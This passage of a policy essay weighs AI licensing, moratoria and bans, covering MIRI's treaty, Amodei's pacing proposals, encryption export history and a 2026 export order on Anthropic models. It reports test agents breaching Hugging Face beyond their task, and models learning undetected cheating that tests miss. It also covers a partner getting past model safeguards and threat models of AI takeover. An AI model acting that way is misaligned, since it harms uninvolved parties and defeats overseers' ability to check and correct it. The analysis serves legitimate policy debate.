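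Breakthrough Journal argues that people have read far too much into this. The agents had impossible tasks, almost unlimited computing budgets and a poorly secured test environment, and OpenAI had deliberately switched off the safeguards that its commercial products use. Breakthrough Journal compares such tests to test flights, which push a prototype to extremes to find out how it fails, and finds no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in models sold to the public.

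The comparison with test flights supports licensing more than it supports the case against it. In the United States, a prototype needs a special certificate before it can fly, and the pilot has to test it over open water or thinly populated country. OpenAI's test, by contrast, reached a company that had not agreed to take part. In *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, MacCarthy and Beier (2026) draw the natural conclusion that policymakers should oversee how companies design and run such experiments. Such oversight is still far less restrictive than stopping development. If a better test environment would have prevented the incident, a rule requiring one may be enough.

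### Whether developers can predict and remove the behaviour

OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs before the Hugging Face breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI's technical report describes agents that used the shared software to communicate with one another in May, and others that compromised it in early July and caused an outage. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI publicly identified its own models five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major developers, according to The Decoder.

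A sceptic can read the same facts as evidence of carelessness, since a more careful company could have acted on any warnings. The Breakthrough Journal article also offers an ordinary explanation of the behaviour, which is that training rewarded undetected cheating and so reinforced it. If so, the remedy is to catch the cheating and stop rewarding it. Amodei calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into what goes wrong, and believes that an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the danger.

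However, if a developer penalises all the cheating it notices, only the cheating it misses still earns a reward. A model that passes every test may therefore be honest or may have learned to cheat in ways the tests miss, and the developer cannot tell which from the test results alone. It might be able to tell by examining what happens inside the model, and Amodei wants time to improve the methods for doing this. Westover (2026) goes further in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, written for the AI Futures Project, a research group. He argues that nobody currently knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe.

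The incidents show that developers did not predict or prevent this behaviour, but it is much harder to show that they could not have. A company that overlooks two months of warnings needs supervision either way, but the choice between a licence and a halt depends heavily on whether developers could have predicted or prevented the behaviour.

### What the developers' own restraint achieved

AI companies had promised to stop development if it became too dangerous. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Bernie Sanders's Senate office, lists promises by Meta to "stop development", by OpenAI to "halt further development", and by Anthropic to pause scaling or delay new models if its safeguards fell behind. But each company decided for itself whether its condition had been met.

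Calls for a general slowdown go back at least to 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, asked in an open letter for a six-month pause in training the largest models. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense then, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. By 2026 many people in the industry were asking for slower progress under the slogan "Pacing the Frontier", and in September Amodei argued for this in his essay, giving two reasons. The first was that AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was his fear, after the Hugging Face incident, that within six to twelve months a similar swarm of agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

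Anthropic's CEO proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with access like an employee's, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments then seek a wider agreement that includes authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to allowing the evaluators in. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, while Elon Musk endorsed the call but said that research was unlikely to slow, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

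On 30 November Amodei published a sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which reports real sacrifices by Anthropic. The company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It had also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. It had imposed a 14-day ban on using any newly trained model that advances the frontier to help develop future models, except on safety work.

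This restraint also has clear limits. Amodei wants the law to impose a wait of 60 to 90 days on everyone, more than four times as long as Anthropic's own wait. He presents the measures as experiments that the company may drop. Zvi finds that the evaluators are not getting the full access promised, because the companies also want to protect their intellectual property. Rivals have also carried on releasing models. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. A six-week delay would halve a three-month lead, and the same piece quotes Amodei calling a delay of that length "very substantial" when American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart.

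There is some evidence that waiting hurts a company less than this suggests. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after the announcement (Parekh, 2026), although one morning's trading is weak evidence about a race that lasts years. Amodei also argues that good practices spread, because talented recruits choose the company that has them and other companies then copy it. But a six-week delay would be harder for a company in fourth place than for Anthropic. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei asked everyone to slow down.

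Karpf is suspicious of Amodei but agrees that an open race for customers and investors is a recipe for terrible outcomes, so he does not want the companies in that race to set the rules. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, complains in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) that Anthropic had backed only one federal bill, which did not contain the sensible measures in the essay. Amodei himself says that nobody should rely on self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. A binding rule would make waiting much less of a disadvantage, because each company would know that rivals under the same law had to wait too.

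### A few visible sites

Enforcing such a rule requires something to inspect. Frontier training requires thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which come from a few suppliers. A building that holds tens of thousands of them needs so much electricity and cooling that its owner can hardly hide it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has warned about superintelligence for many years, relies heavily on frontier training's need for these chips.

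Knowledge of how to train a model is much easier to move. Westover worries that spies could steal a company's algorithms even if the company never builds or releases a dangerous model. Researchers could also find ways to spread one training run over many small sites. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) mentions that an international agreement might have to prohibit research into such decentralised methods, because they would undermine its inspections. Such a ban would mean policing what scientists study, which is far harder than counting chips and far more objectionable in a free country.

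A government may also have no authority over a site it can see, as when the American government watches a Chinese data centre by satellite. Westover replies that the United States has a lead of several months, which is worth more than it looks because much Chinese progress builds on American work. If so, slowing American development would also slow Chinese development somewhat. Sites will also become harder to spot as training costs fall, so the premise that they are visible is the one most likely to stop being true.

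### From the premises to a licence, a moratorium or a ban

People who accept all five premises still disagree about what to do, mainly because they disagree about whether anyone can tell a safe model from a dangerous one.

| Conclusion | What its supporters must believe about telling safe models from dangerous ones | What else they need |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | Outside testers can do it well enough now | An authority willing to refuse |
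| Moratorium | Nobody can do it yet, but research may get there | A sensible condition for ending the halt |
| Permanent ban | Nobody will ever do it reliably enough, given the stakes | Enforcement everywhere, without end |

Amodei's position is close to licensing. The Decoder reports that he wants qualified outsiders to test models for dangers such as biological weapons and loss of control, and an agency that can block or withdraw a model, and that he cites aircraft inspection as a precedent. This is a licence only if a company must wait for the inspection. In his second essay, he proposes extending the power to block to training and internal use.

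Westover thinks this approach, which he calls safety-case-based pacing, will fail for now. It requires a company to argue convincingly that its model will not cause harm or escape human control, and to halt if auditors are unconvinced. Since nobody knows what a convincing argument would look like, he expects auditors to fall back on unprincipled judgement, under heavy pressure to approve. Companies would then carry on as before, but with official approval. He compares the plan to driving towards a cliff and intending to brake near the edge, when the brakes may be weaker than the driver thinks.

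One could answer that an authority that cannot tell whether a system is safe should refuse a licence. Licensing with the burden of proof on the developer would then work as a moratorium until the science improved. That is right in principle, and Westover's objection is a prediction about how officials would behave. He prefers rules that leave them less to judge, such as forbidding companies to use any model less than six months old for AI research, or cutting the computing power they use for it to a tenth of its level at the end of 2026, or to zero.

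The Sanders–Casar bill's condition for ending its moratorium does not match the best reason for having one, which is that nobody can yet tell which models are safe. The pause would end once a new department had staff and rules, even if nobody could yet identify safe models. A condition that matched the reason would be harder to write and might never be met, which is why opponents suspect that "temporary" means permanent. Amodei calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, AI's benefits are great, and he believes that companies can build it safely. Zvi notes that Amodei does not explain this belief, or why Anthropic would notice if it became false.

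### The ban in its strongest form

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI make the most uncompromising version of the argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Engineers do not design a modern AI system piece by piece. They train it until it behaves as they want, and in new circumstances it may pursue something they never intended. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a system far more capable than people would use resources that people need, and would win any conflict over them. The strongest support for a ban comes from their claim that superintelligence can't be made safe by trial and error. Aircraft became safe because engineers studied crashes, but methods developed on weaker AI systems would have to work the first time on one able to defeat its makers, because nobody would be left to study a failure.

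Amodei expects to learn from today's models how to make future ones safe, but Yudkowsky and Soares expect those lessons to fail when they are needed. Neither side can run an experiment that would settle the disagreement, but the harm would be greater if Amodei were wrong.

MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt dangerous advances while letting people keep using current, safe AI. The halt would be a moratorium, though perhaps a very long one, lasting until development could proceed without catastrophic risk. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the treaty would require monitoring of training runs above 10^22 operations and prohibit post-training above 10^23 and any training above 10^24. That last limit is a tenth of the threshold in the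 Sanders–Casar bill, and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was trained with about 38 times as many operations as the limit allows.

The treaty would also cover any cluster of chips equivalent to 16 or more H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip. If each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 16 of them would need about 18 days to reach 10^22 operations and almost five years to reach 10^24. A group just below the limit could therefore do little damage in secret, unless better algorithms let it do much more with the same chips. If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* calls its numbers guesses, but it advises against smaller first steps because "the situation is already clearly out-of-hand".

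People who think the danger is overstated want an account of how today's models could lead to human extinction. A 2025 study by RAND, a research institute, ruled out extinction by nuclear war because there are too few warheads, but considered it plausible that AI could secretly produce enough greenhouse gases to cause extinction. An article in Breakthrough Journal raises the question of why an AI able to commandeer that much industry could not make more warheads. Yudkowsky and Soares usually answer demands for a specific account by saying that a novice cannot predict a chess master's moves but can predict who will win. That prediction is reasonable in chess because we have watched masters play. We have no such record for superintelligence, so the comparison assumes much of what a skeptic would dispute.

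The same paper calls the concept of misalignment incoherent, since people apply it both to models that follow harmful instructions and to models that ignore harmless ones. This is a reasonable objection to the word, but the case for a ban doesn't depend on the concept. About 700 agents attacked a company that nobody had asked them to attack, and supporters of a ban worry about what more capable agents would do.

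Other critics doubt that any government could enforce a ban abroad. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected Amodei's proposal for a much milder slowdown, and that China's Global Times called it an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. China might respond differently to a treaty, because a treaty would bind both countries, whereas Amodei wanted to keep restricting China's access to chips. In the published version of MIRI's proposal, Scher, Abecassis and Barnett (2026) believe that the proposal would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but concede that the political will does not exist.

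Four in five American voters want AI safety rules even if the rules slow development, according to Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*. But wanting safety rules falls well short of supporting a ban, and the president would probably veto even a strong domestic law. With 56 Democrats in the Senate and about 250 in the House, an override would need some 11 Republican senators and 40 Republican representatives.

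MIRI modelled its treaty's statement of purpose on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined that treaty and built nuclear weapons, and North Korea joined, left and built them too. Four exceptions in more than half a century is fewer than many people expected. But if Yudkowsky and Soares are right about superintelligence, a single exception would be fatal, so MIRI's treaty would have to work far better than the nuclear one. It could still delay superintelligence by years, and someone who accepts their premises would think the delay well worth the sacrifices.

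## Objections about definition, market power and government discretion

Critics of licensing doubt that officials could define a safe model, expect the leading companies to benefit, and fear that a government might misuse the power to refuse licences. Most do not argue that licensing is too weak, although it requires much less of governments than MIRI's treaty does.

### A standard for a product with no fixed use

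Regulators usually test a product under conditions similar to those in which it will be used. Crash tests, for example, copy the kinds of collision that happen on real roads. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues point out in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* that a general-purpose AI model has no particular use for a test to copy. The same model drafts contracts, repairs software and answers questions about viruses, so researchers call such models "taskless". A regulator would have to write its standard before anyone knew how customers would use the model.

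American regulators already license AI when its use is known. By October 2022 the FDA had approved more than 500 medical devices containing AI, the first in 1995. If a device looks for one disease in one kind of scan, regulators can test whether it finds the disease often enough. Updates are harder to regulate, because a device may work worse on a new group of patients until someone adapts it. The FDA has begun to let manufacturers describe some future changes in advance and have them approved along with the device, but the developer of a general-purpose model could hardly do the same.

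Supporters of licensing can reply that a licence need not certify every use. Only a few kinds of catastrophe motivate licensing, so officials could assess only whether a model gives substantial help with, for example, making a biological weapon or attacking a power grid. This answers much of the objection, though someone would still have to define "substantial".

Guha and colleagues discuss a 2023 exercise at MIT in which chatbots gave students pointers towards causing a pandemic, and they found that Wikipedia offered much the same help. That finding is out of date because models have improved enormously since then, but an authority must still decide what to compare a new model with. It may find that the model provides a great deal of extra help compared with a library, but very little compared with the open-weight models already in circulation.

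Tom Wheeler, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) from 2013 to 2017, suggests a way round the problem in *Licensing AI is not the answer* (Brookings, 2024). He rejects licences but wants a new agency to set standards for the effects of AI, whatever its design. The FCC does this for anything that emits a radio signal. It had to certify Tickle Me Elmo, a talking doll, because the doll could have interfered with other signals. But nobody has an instrument that can measure how much a model would add to an attack, the way engineers can measure a doll's radio signal.

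The authority would also need time and skilled staff. Between 1986 and 1992, the FDA took a median of 2.8 years to review a drug application. By 2018 the median for standard applications had fallen to 10.1 months, though Guha and colleagues cite research suggesting that the FDA achieved this partly by accepting less evidence. A frontier model held back for ten months would probably be behind its foreign rivals by the time it was released. Making every developer wait that long would in effect impose a moratorium without a vote in the legislature.

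The objection is therefore strong against a licence meant to sort safe models from dangerous ones, but much weaker against one based on things an inspector can check today, such as whether a company guards its weights and keeps its test systems off the internet.

### Licences and the companies that already lead

Licensing may exclude honest competitors as well as reckless developers. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, argue that if only a handful of companies may build the best models, society will depend on a few similar systems. A security flaw in a model used by thousands of apps affects all of them.

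The same dependence can repeat one mistake across many decisions. Suppose five employers each wrongly reject 30% of good applicants. If they judge independently, all five will reject the same good applicant about 0.24% of the time. If they all use one model that makes the same mistakes for each employer, the figure is 30%. Kapoor and Narayanan add that a few companies would decide what hundreds of millions of people may discuss with a chatbot, and that these companies could dismiss critics of AI policy as outsiders who have never worked with the best models.

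In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research group fast.ai, worries mainly about the gap in power between people who can reach a model only through a restricted service and those who hold the full model and can study it, retrain it and use it without limits. He thinks this gap could destroy a society if AI becomes as powerful as its makers expect. He expects that anyone who wanted power would try to steal the model's weights or take over the companies and government offices that control them. He wants governments to regulate risky uses of AI rather than its development.

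Howard supports that proposal by claiming that developing a model cannot do harm, because a model does nothing until someone uses it. But the agents that broke into Hugging Face were being tested at the time. If a test counts as a "use", then a law that regulates use has to apply inside the laboratory, which is most of what supporters of a development licence want.

Wheeler bases his objection on experience with the FCC, which administers more than three million licences to use the airwaves. Broadcasters originally received theirs on the understanding that they would serve the public with a diversity of voices, competition and fairness. The industry gradually got those duties weakened or removed but kept its exclusive rights. Wheeler concludes that the licences created economic power, which their holders turned into political power.

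Evidence from other industries is mixed. Guha and colleagues cite an estimate that the median cost of bringing a new drug to market is $985 million, which few newcomers can afford. They also cite research linking lobbying by doctors to stricter licensing of health workers. But some studies found that the quality of care improved after governments began licensing certain health occupations, so licensing can protect both patients and the incomes of licence holders.

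Much of the concentration in frontier AI already exists without licensing. Only five to ten American firms build frontier models. Kapoor and Narayanan's own example of a model that thousands of apps depended on was GPT-3.5, which gained that position in an open market. A licence also need not cost much by industry standards. If applying cost $20 million, it would add 2% to the cost of a $1 billion project. It would add 40% to the cost of a $50 million project, but a high compute threshold would exempt most projects of that size.

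Developers of open-weight models have a stronger objection. As Howard points out, a company that publishes its weights can never make the same promises about misuse as a company that hosts its model, because anyone may retrain the published model. A release licence with a strict standard on misuse would in effect ban open-weight models at the frontier, and those models are the main check on what the leading companies can charge. Whether such a ban is justified depends on how dangerous the models are, but supporters of licensing should count the loss of competition as a disadvantage.

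### Unenforceable and stifling at once

Kapoor and Narayanan say that a licensing rule would be unenforceable and would stifle competition. A natural objection is that these claims can hardly both be true, since a rule that developers can ignore does not hold them back.

A licensing rule can stifle competition without preventing catastrophe, and pirate radio offers a parallel. Wheeler's FCC restricted every lawful broadcaster in the country, yet it still had to hunt down a station that consisted of a laptop and a cheap transmitter hidden in a Brooklyn attic. If ten groups can build a dangerous model and nine obey the law, the rule stifles competition because it restricts most developers. But it fails to prevent a catastrophe if the one group that disobeys is enough to cause it.

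The retort does expose an exaggeration. A pirate radio station covers a much smaller area than a licensed one. Similarly, if building the most dangerous models takes thousands of chips, the developers who can hide will mostly have weaker models, and the licence will have achieved much of its purpose. Kapoor and Narayanan partly concede this when they write that a rule limited to the most powerful models is perhaps more feasible, but would work for a few years at most before training became too cheap to police.

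The two complaints are therefore strongest at different times. The rule does most harm to competition while it still constrains developers, and it fails to contain the danger once training is cheap enough for people to evade it. A critic who stresses the harm to competition should admit that the rule also provides some safety in those years.

### Permission as an instrument of power

These objections assume that officials want to apply the law honestly. Howard calls the board that would license frontier models potentially "the most powerful group in the world", and such a board would attract people who wanted to use its power for other purposes.

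The vaguer the licensing standard, the greater the danger that officials will abuse it. An engineer whose bridge bears the 40 tonnes required by law has little to fear from a hostile official. But a company can never be sure that it has complied with a rule that its model must not endanger national security, so it has good reason to please the official in other ways. It might drop a lawsuit, hire the right lobbyist or keep quiet about a policy it dislikes. The official would never have to refuse a licence, and outsiders would find the influence almost impossible to prove.

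American export controls on encryption in the 1990s and on two AI models in June 2026 show how officials behave when they can withhold permission, although neither case involved a licence to develop AI.

### Encryption as a weapon of war

Until late 1996 the US government listed most encryption software as a munition, alongside missiles and tanks. Anyone exporting it needed a State Department licence under the Arms Export Control Act. Mark and Scher (2025) recount in *Governing AI R&D* that the rule covered software "with the capability of maintaining secrecy or confidentiality of information". The government feared that strong encryption would hide foreign messages from American intelligence.

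Companies could generally export only weakened products, often with 40-bit keys. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and in January 1997 a graduate student at Berkeley used about 250 computers to find one in three and a half hours. A 128-bit key, already common in software sold domestically, has about 3 × 10^26 times as many possible values.

In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program that gave ordinary people strong encryption. Others put it on the internet, and it soon spread abroad. Federal investigators spent about three years examining whether Zimmermann had exported a munition without a licence, and prosecutors dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him. Meanwhile, MIT Press had published the program's source code as a book. The export rules did not restrict printed books, so a foreigner could lawfully buy the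 book, scan its pages and rebuild the program.

Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish it. He told a federal district court that the rules kept him from teaching it, presenting it at conferences or discussing it online. In 1996 the court agreed that the licensing scheme was a prior restraint, meaning a rule that stops people from speaking until an official approves. A panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled in his favor in 1999, but the Ninth Circuit then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case.

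The government relaxed its encryption export rules before the courts settled the matter. President Clinton had moved most commercial encryption to the Commerce Department's less restrictive export list in late 1996. In January 2000 the department let companies export most retail encryption products after a single review and programmers publish source code online if they notified the government. In April 2000 another appeals court, the Sixth Circuit, ruled that source code is protected expression, but the Supreme Court never took up the question.

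In 2015, fifteen years after the controls lapsed, researchers found that many websites still accepted the weak export-grade keys that officials had demanded in the 1990s. An attacker could trick a browser and a website into using these keys and then read the traffic, which put Americans at risk.

PGP resembles an open-weight model because neither can be recalled once a single copy has been published. In June 2026, by contrast, an American company switched off two hosted models within hours of receiving a letter.

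### The export licence for Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. They shared an underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for defending computer systems. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) records that a government order arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the order.

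From then on, Anthropic needed a licence to give either model to anyone abroad, or to any foreign national anywhere, including its own employees. The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* describes a letter in which Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and told the company how to apply for a licence, but did not say why the restrictions were necessary. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality as they logged in, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.

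Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department tell one company that a particular export needs a licence, without publishing a general rule. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and on a regulation that allows controls where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

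The law firm Mayer Brown finds the letter novel in several ways. The department had never before treated an AI model as controlled technology. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had also advised companies that letting a foreigner use software over the internet was not an export as long as no technology or source code was transferred. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that legislators thought it lacked that power. The letter also turned a rule about the spies of particular countries into a licence requirement for all foreigners.

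The department partly lifted the controls on 26 June. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that Lutnick, in a second letter, let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos without a licence, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's. Fable remained unavailable. The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Anthropic restored general access to Fable the next day.

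The government acted because officials feared that hostile actors could get past Fable's safeguards and use the model for cyberattacks. Officials said that a "trusted partner" had already found a way past them, and CNN learned that the partner was Amazon (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic that froze its most advanced*). Semafor also reports American concern that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners with close links to China. A Commerce Department spokesman cited the two weeks between the letters as evidence that the government could deal with a threat quickly.

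Anthropic called the finding narrow and the response disproportionate. It said it had received only verbal evidence, and that less capable models already on sale could produce the same results. It argued that no company could release a frontier model if every such finding led to a recall. It also said that the US government and other testers had together spent thousands of hours trying to defeat Fable's safeguards before the launch. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that government researchers considered both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. All these claims come from a company with a great deal of money at stake, and the government published no detailed reply.

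Others have wondered whether politics played a part. Earlier in the year, the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let it use Claude for surveillance or autonomous warfare, and Anthropic had sued. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Amodei had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and Bove notes that open hostility with the administration could have obstructed the sale.

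These facts show an opportunity for retaliation and perhaps a motive, but not that retaliation happened. In the same month, the White House asked OpenAI, which had no such quarrel with the Pentagon, to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners. That request fits a general alarm about hacking better than a grudge. A sceptic can answer that OpenAI received a request, while Anthropic received an order with criminal penalties.

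The controls ended after Anthropic trained a new safeguard that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocks more harmless requests during routine programming. The company had also promised to give government testers early access to important new models and their safeguards, report serious ways round the safeguards quickly, supply staff and computing power for joint research, and work towards a voluntary industry-wide standard. Lutnick said his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable, which describes a licence decision even though the executive order of 2 June had provided for voluntary review.

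Anthropic and the government studied the same report but disagreed about how serious it was, and they had no agreed scale to settle the matter. Anthropic's customers lost access for almost three weeks because of this definition problem, which Guha and colleagues described. Anthropic has since proposed a scale with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It would score a safeguard failure on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, and how easy it is to use and to find.

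### What the June case can show

One case shows that an American official can take a leading AI model off the market worldwide, three days after its release, without publishing a standard or giving the company a written reason. A single case is too little evidence to establish how often officials would abuse that power, or whether they abused it here.

The order took effect within hours, which counts against the idea that governments are always too slow for AI. But the department saved time by leaving out the explanation, the hearing and the published rule, which protect a company from a mistaken or spiteful official. The FRONTIER Act's stop order would be almost as quick, but the official who issued it would have to give reasons.

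The order's damage spread well beyond the foreigners it targeted. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) describes an American company whose legal software depended on Anthropic's models and whose programmers included Canadians working from Canada. The company called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential". The UK's AI Security Institute, which had been testing the models for dangers, also lost access. Other customers had to search their software for tools that might send requests to the forbidden models, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

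Much of this harm came from the choice of legal tool. A rule about nationality works far worse for a website with hundreds of millions of users than for a crate of machine parts addressed to one recipient. A release licence would have been decided before customers had built anything on the model, so a refusal would have disrupted far fewer of them. Opponents of licensing can fairly cite the events of June as a warning about official discretion, but those events are weaker evidence of the harm that a licence designed by Congress for the purpose would do.

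Anthropic said in June that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Axios' *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon* (2026) reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI disliked the case-by-case approach and were pressing the administration to write down a procedure. A written procedure would limit officials' freedom to act arbitrarily, but it would also make the power to block releases permanent and routine, which is what Howard fears.

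No court ruled on any of this. Legion had argued that the order exceeded the Export Control Reform Act, but it dropped its suit once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). Export cases often end this way. The D.C. Circuit (2007) dismissed an appeal over refused arms-export licences because the State Department had decided to stop refusing them. In W.D. Tex.'s *Defense Distributed et al v. United States Department of State et al* (2023), a case about computer files for printing guns, the government argued that the claims were moot because the department no longer regulated the files. Lifting a restriction gives the challenger most of what it wanted, but other companies still don't know what the government may do.

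### What the Constitution allows

Mark and Scher conclude that American courts would probably accept a well-drafted AI licensing law requiring approval before release. They expect most of the legal difficulties to come from administrative law. Scher works at MIRI, which wants AI development halted, so readers might expect this optimism.

Under the "major questions" doctrine, an agency needs clear authority from Congress before it makes a decision of vast economic and political importance. A president therefore could not safely base a general AI licensing system on older statutes. Congress would have to pass a new statute, such as the Sanders–Casar bill. Export controls are a partial exception in practice, because Congress has exempted them from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, which people usually use to challenge agency decisions. A company can still argue that the agency exceeded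 its powers, but it can't use several easier arguments.

Even after Congress passed a new statute, an agency would normally have to publish a proposed rule, invite comments and respond to them, which often takes more than a year. Mark and Scher think this may be too slow for AI. Congress could let the agency move faster or give it a broad mandate, but a broader mandate would give officials more freedom to decide cases as they pleased.

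Due process is a smaller problem. Once the law gives a developer the right to build or sell a model, the government generally cannot take that right away without giving the developer notice and a chance to respond. Mark and Scher think this poses a negligible risk to a licensing law, but they advise legislators to state exactly what a licence entitles a developer to do and when the entitlement begins.

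The First Amendment matters most where a rule affects what people write and publish. Mark and Scher think it probably protects the algorithms used to build a model, because people read and discuss them, but not the weights, which are billions of numbers that nobody reads. They draw partly on Bernstein's case, which does not bind other courts. If judges decided that releasing a model was speech, they would probably treat a licensing requirement as an administrative prior restraint, which they can uphold if the procedure is fair.

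In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required film censors to decide quickly, go to court promptly and bear the burden of proof. The first two requirements would usefully check an AI licensing office. The third would be a serious problem for it. The strongest version of licensing makes the developer prove that a model is safe, but under this requirement the office would have to prove that the model is dangerous, and nobody yet knows how to prove either about a very capable model.

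Restrictions on research would face a much harder test in court. Mark and Scher expect courts to presume a rule unconstitutional if it forbade scientists to publish methods of training AI, as the government forbids them to publish some nuclear secrets. The government would have to show that publication posed a "direct, immediate, and irreparable" threat. Courts could apply the same presumption to MIRI's proposed limits on research into decentralised training. However, in 1979 a federal judge stopped a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped that case too, six months later, after a newspaper published similar information.

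## How long a restriction on AI models can hold

Even if a licensing law survived every court challenge, the capability that worried Congress could still spread beyond licensed companies in four ways. Training could become cheap enough for an unlicensed group to afford, another developer could publish the weights of a comparable model, someone could steal or copy the original, or a foreign laboratory could build its own. The diffusion lag is the time between a capability's first appearance in a frontier model and its appearance in models anyone can obtain. The policy researcher Helen Toner calls this period an adaptation buffer when defenders use it to prepare.

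### Cheaper training

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) attributes the falling cost of training to better hardware, which gives a developer more operations per dollar, and better algorithms, which give more performance per operation. Between 2006 and 2021, the number of operations a dollar could buy on AI chips doubled about every two years. Together, better hardware and algorithms cut the cost of training a program to label images with 93% accuracy on a standard test from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

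Pilz and his co-authors describe two effects of cheaper training. The access effect is that more people can reach a given level of performance each year, because it costs less. The performance effect is that a given budget buys more performance each year. The biggest spenders therefore usually discover new capabilities, including dangerous ones, and smaller developers reproduce them later. A law that covers only the biggest training runs can catch a dangerous capability when it first appears, but will miss the smaller runs that later reproduce it.

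How long a legal threshold covers a capability depends on how fast algorithms improve. If a capability needs C operations today and efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, it will need C / g^t operations after t years. It falls below a threshold of L operations after log(C/L) / log(g) years. The table applies this formula to a capability that needs 10^26 operations today.

| Yearly efficiency gain (g) | Time until it needs under 10^25 | Time until it needs under 10^24 |
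|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 6 | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |
| 10 | 1 year | 2 years |
| 60 | about 7 months | about 13.5 months |

Making the threshold ten times stricter extends the restriction by only one more interval of the same length. An authority could instead lower the threshold every year, but it would have to divide it by g each time to keep up. At g = 10, a threshold of 10^25 would have to fall within three years to 10^22, the level at which MIRI's treaty would start monitoring. The authority would then be supervising projects that fit in a single server rack.

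Researchers disagree widely about the value of g. The lowest rate in the table comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which estimates that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, a gain of roughly 2.8 times a year. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) put many tests on one scale to compare models that had never been evaluated on the same test. Their estimates were higher, though broadly consistent with earlier work. The rate of 6 represents such estimates.

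The rate of 60 comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). The paper drew trend lines through models from 2023 to 2025 that reached a given score with less compute than any earlier model. The weighted average of the lines' rates was 60, but the median was 16. The paper forecast a rate of about 20 for the following year, with an 80% chance that the true rate would lie between 2 and 200.

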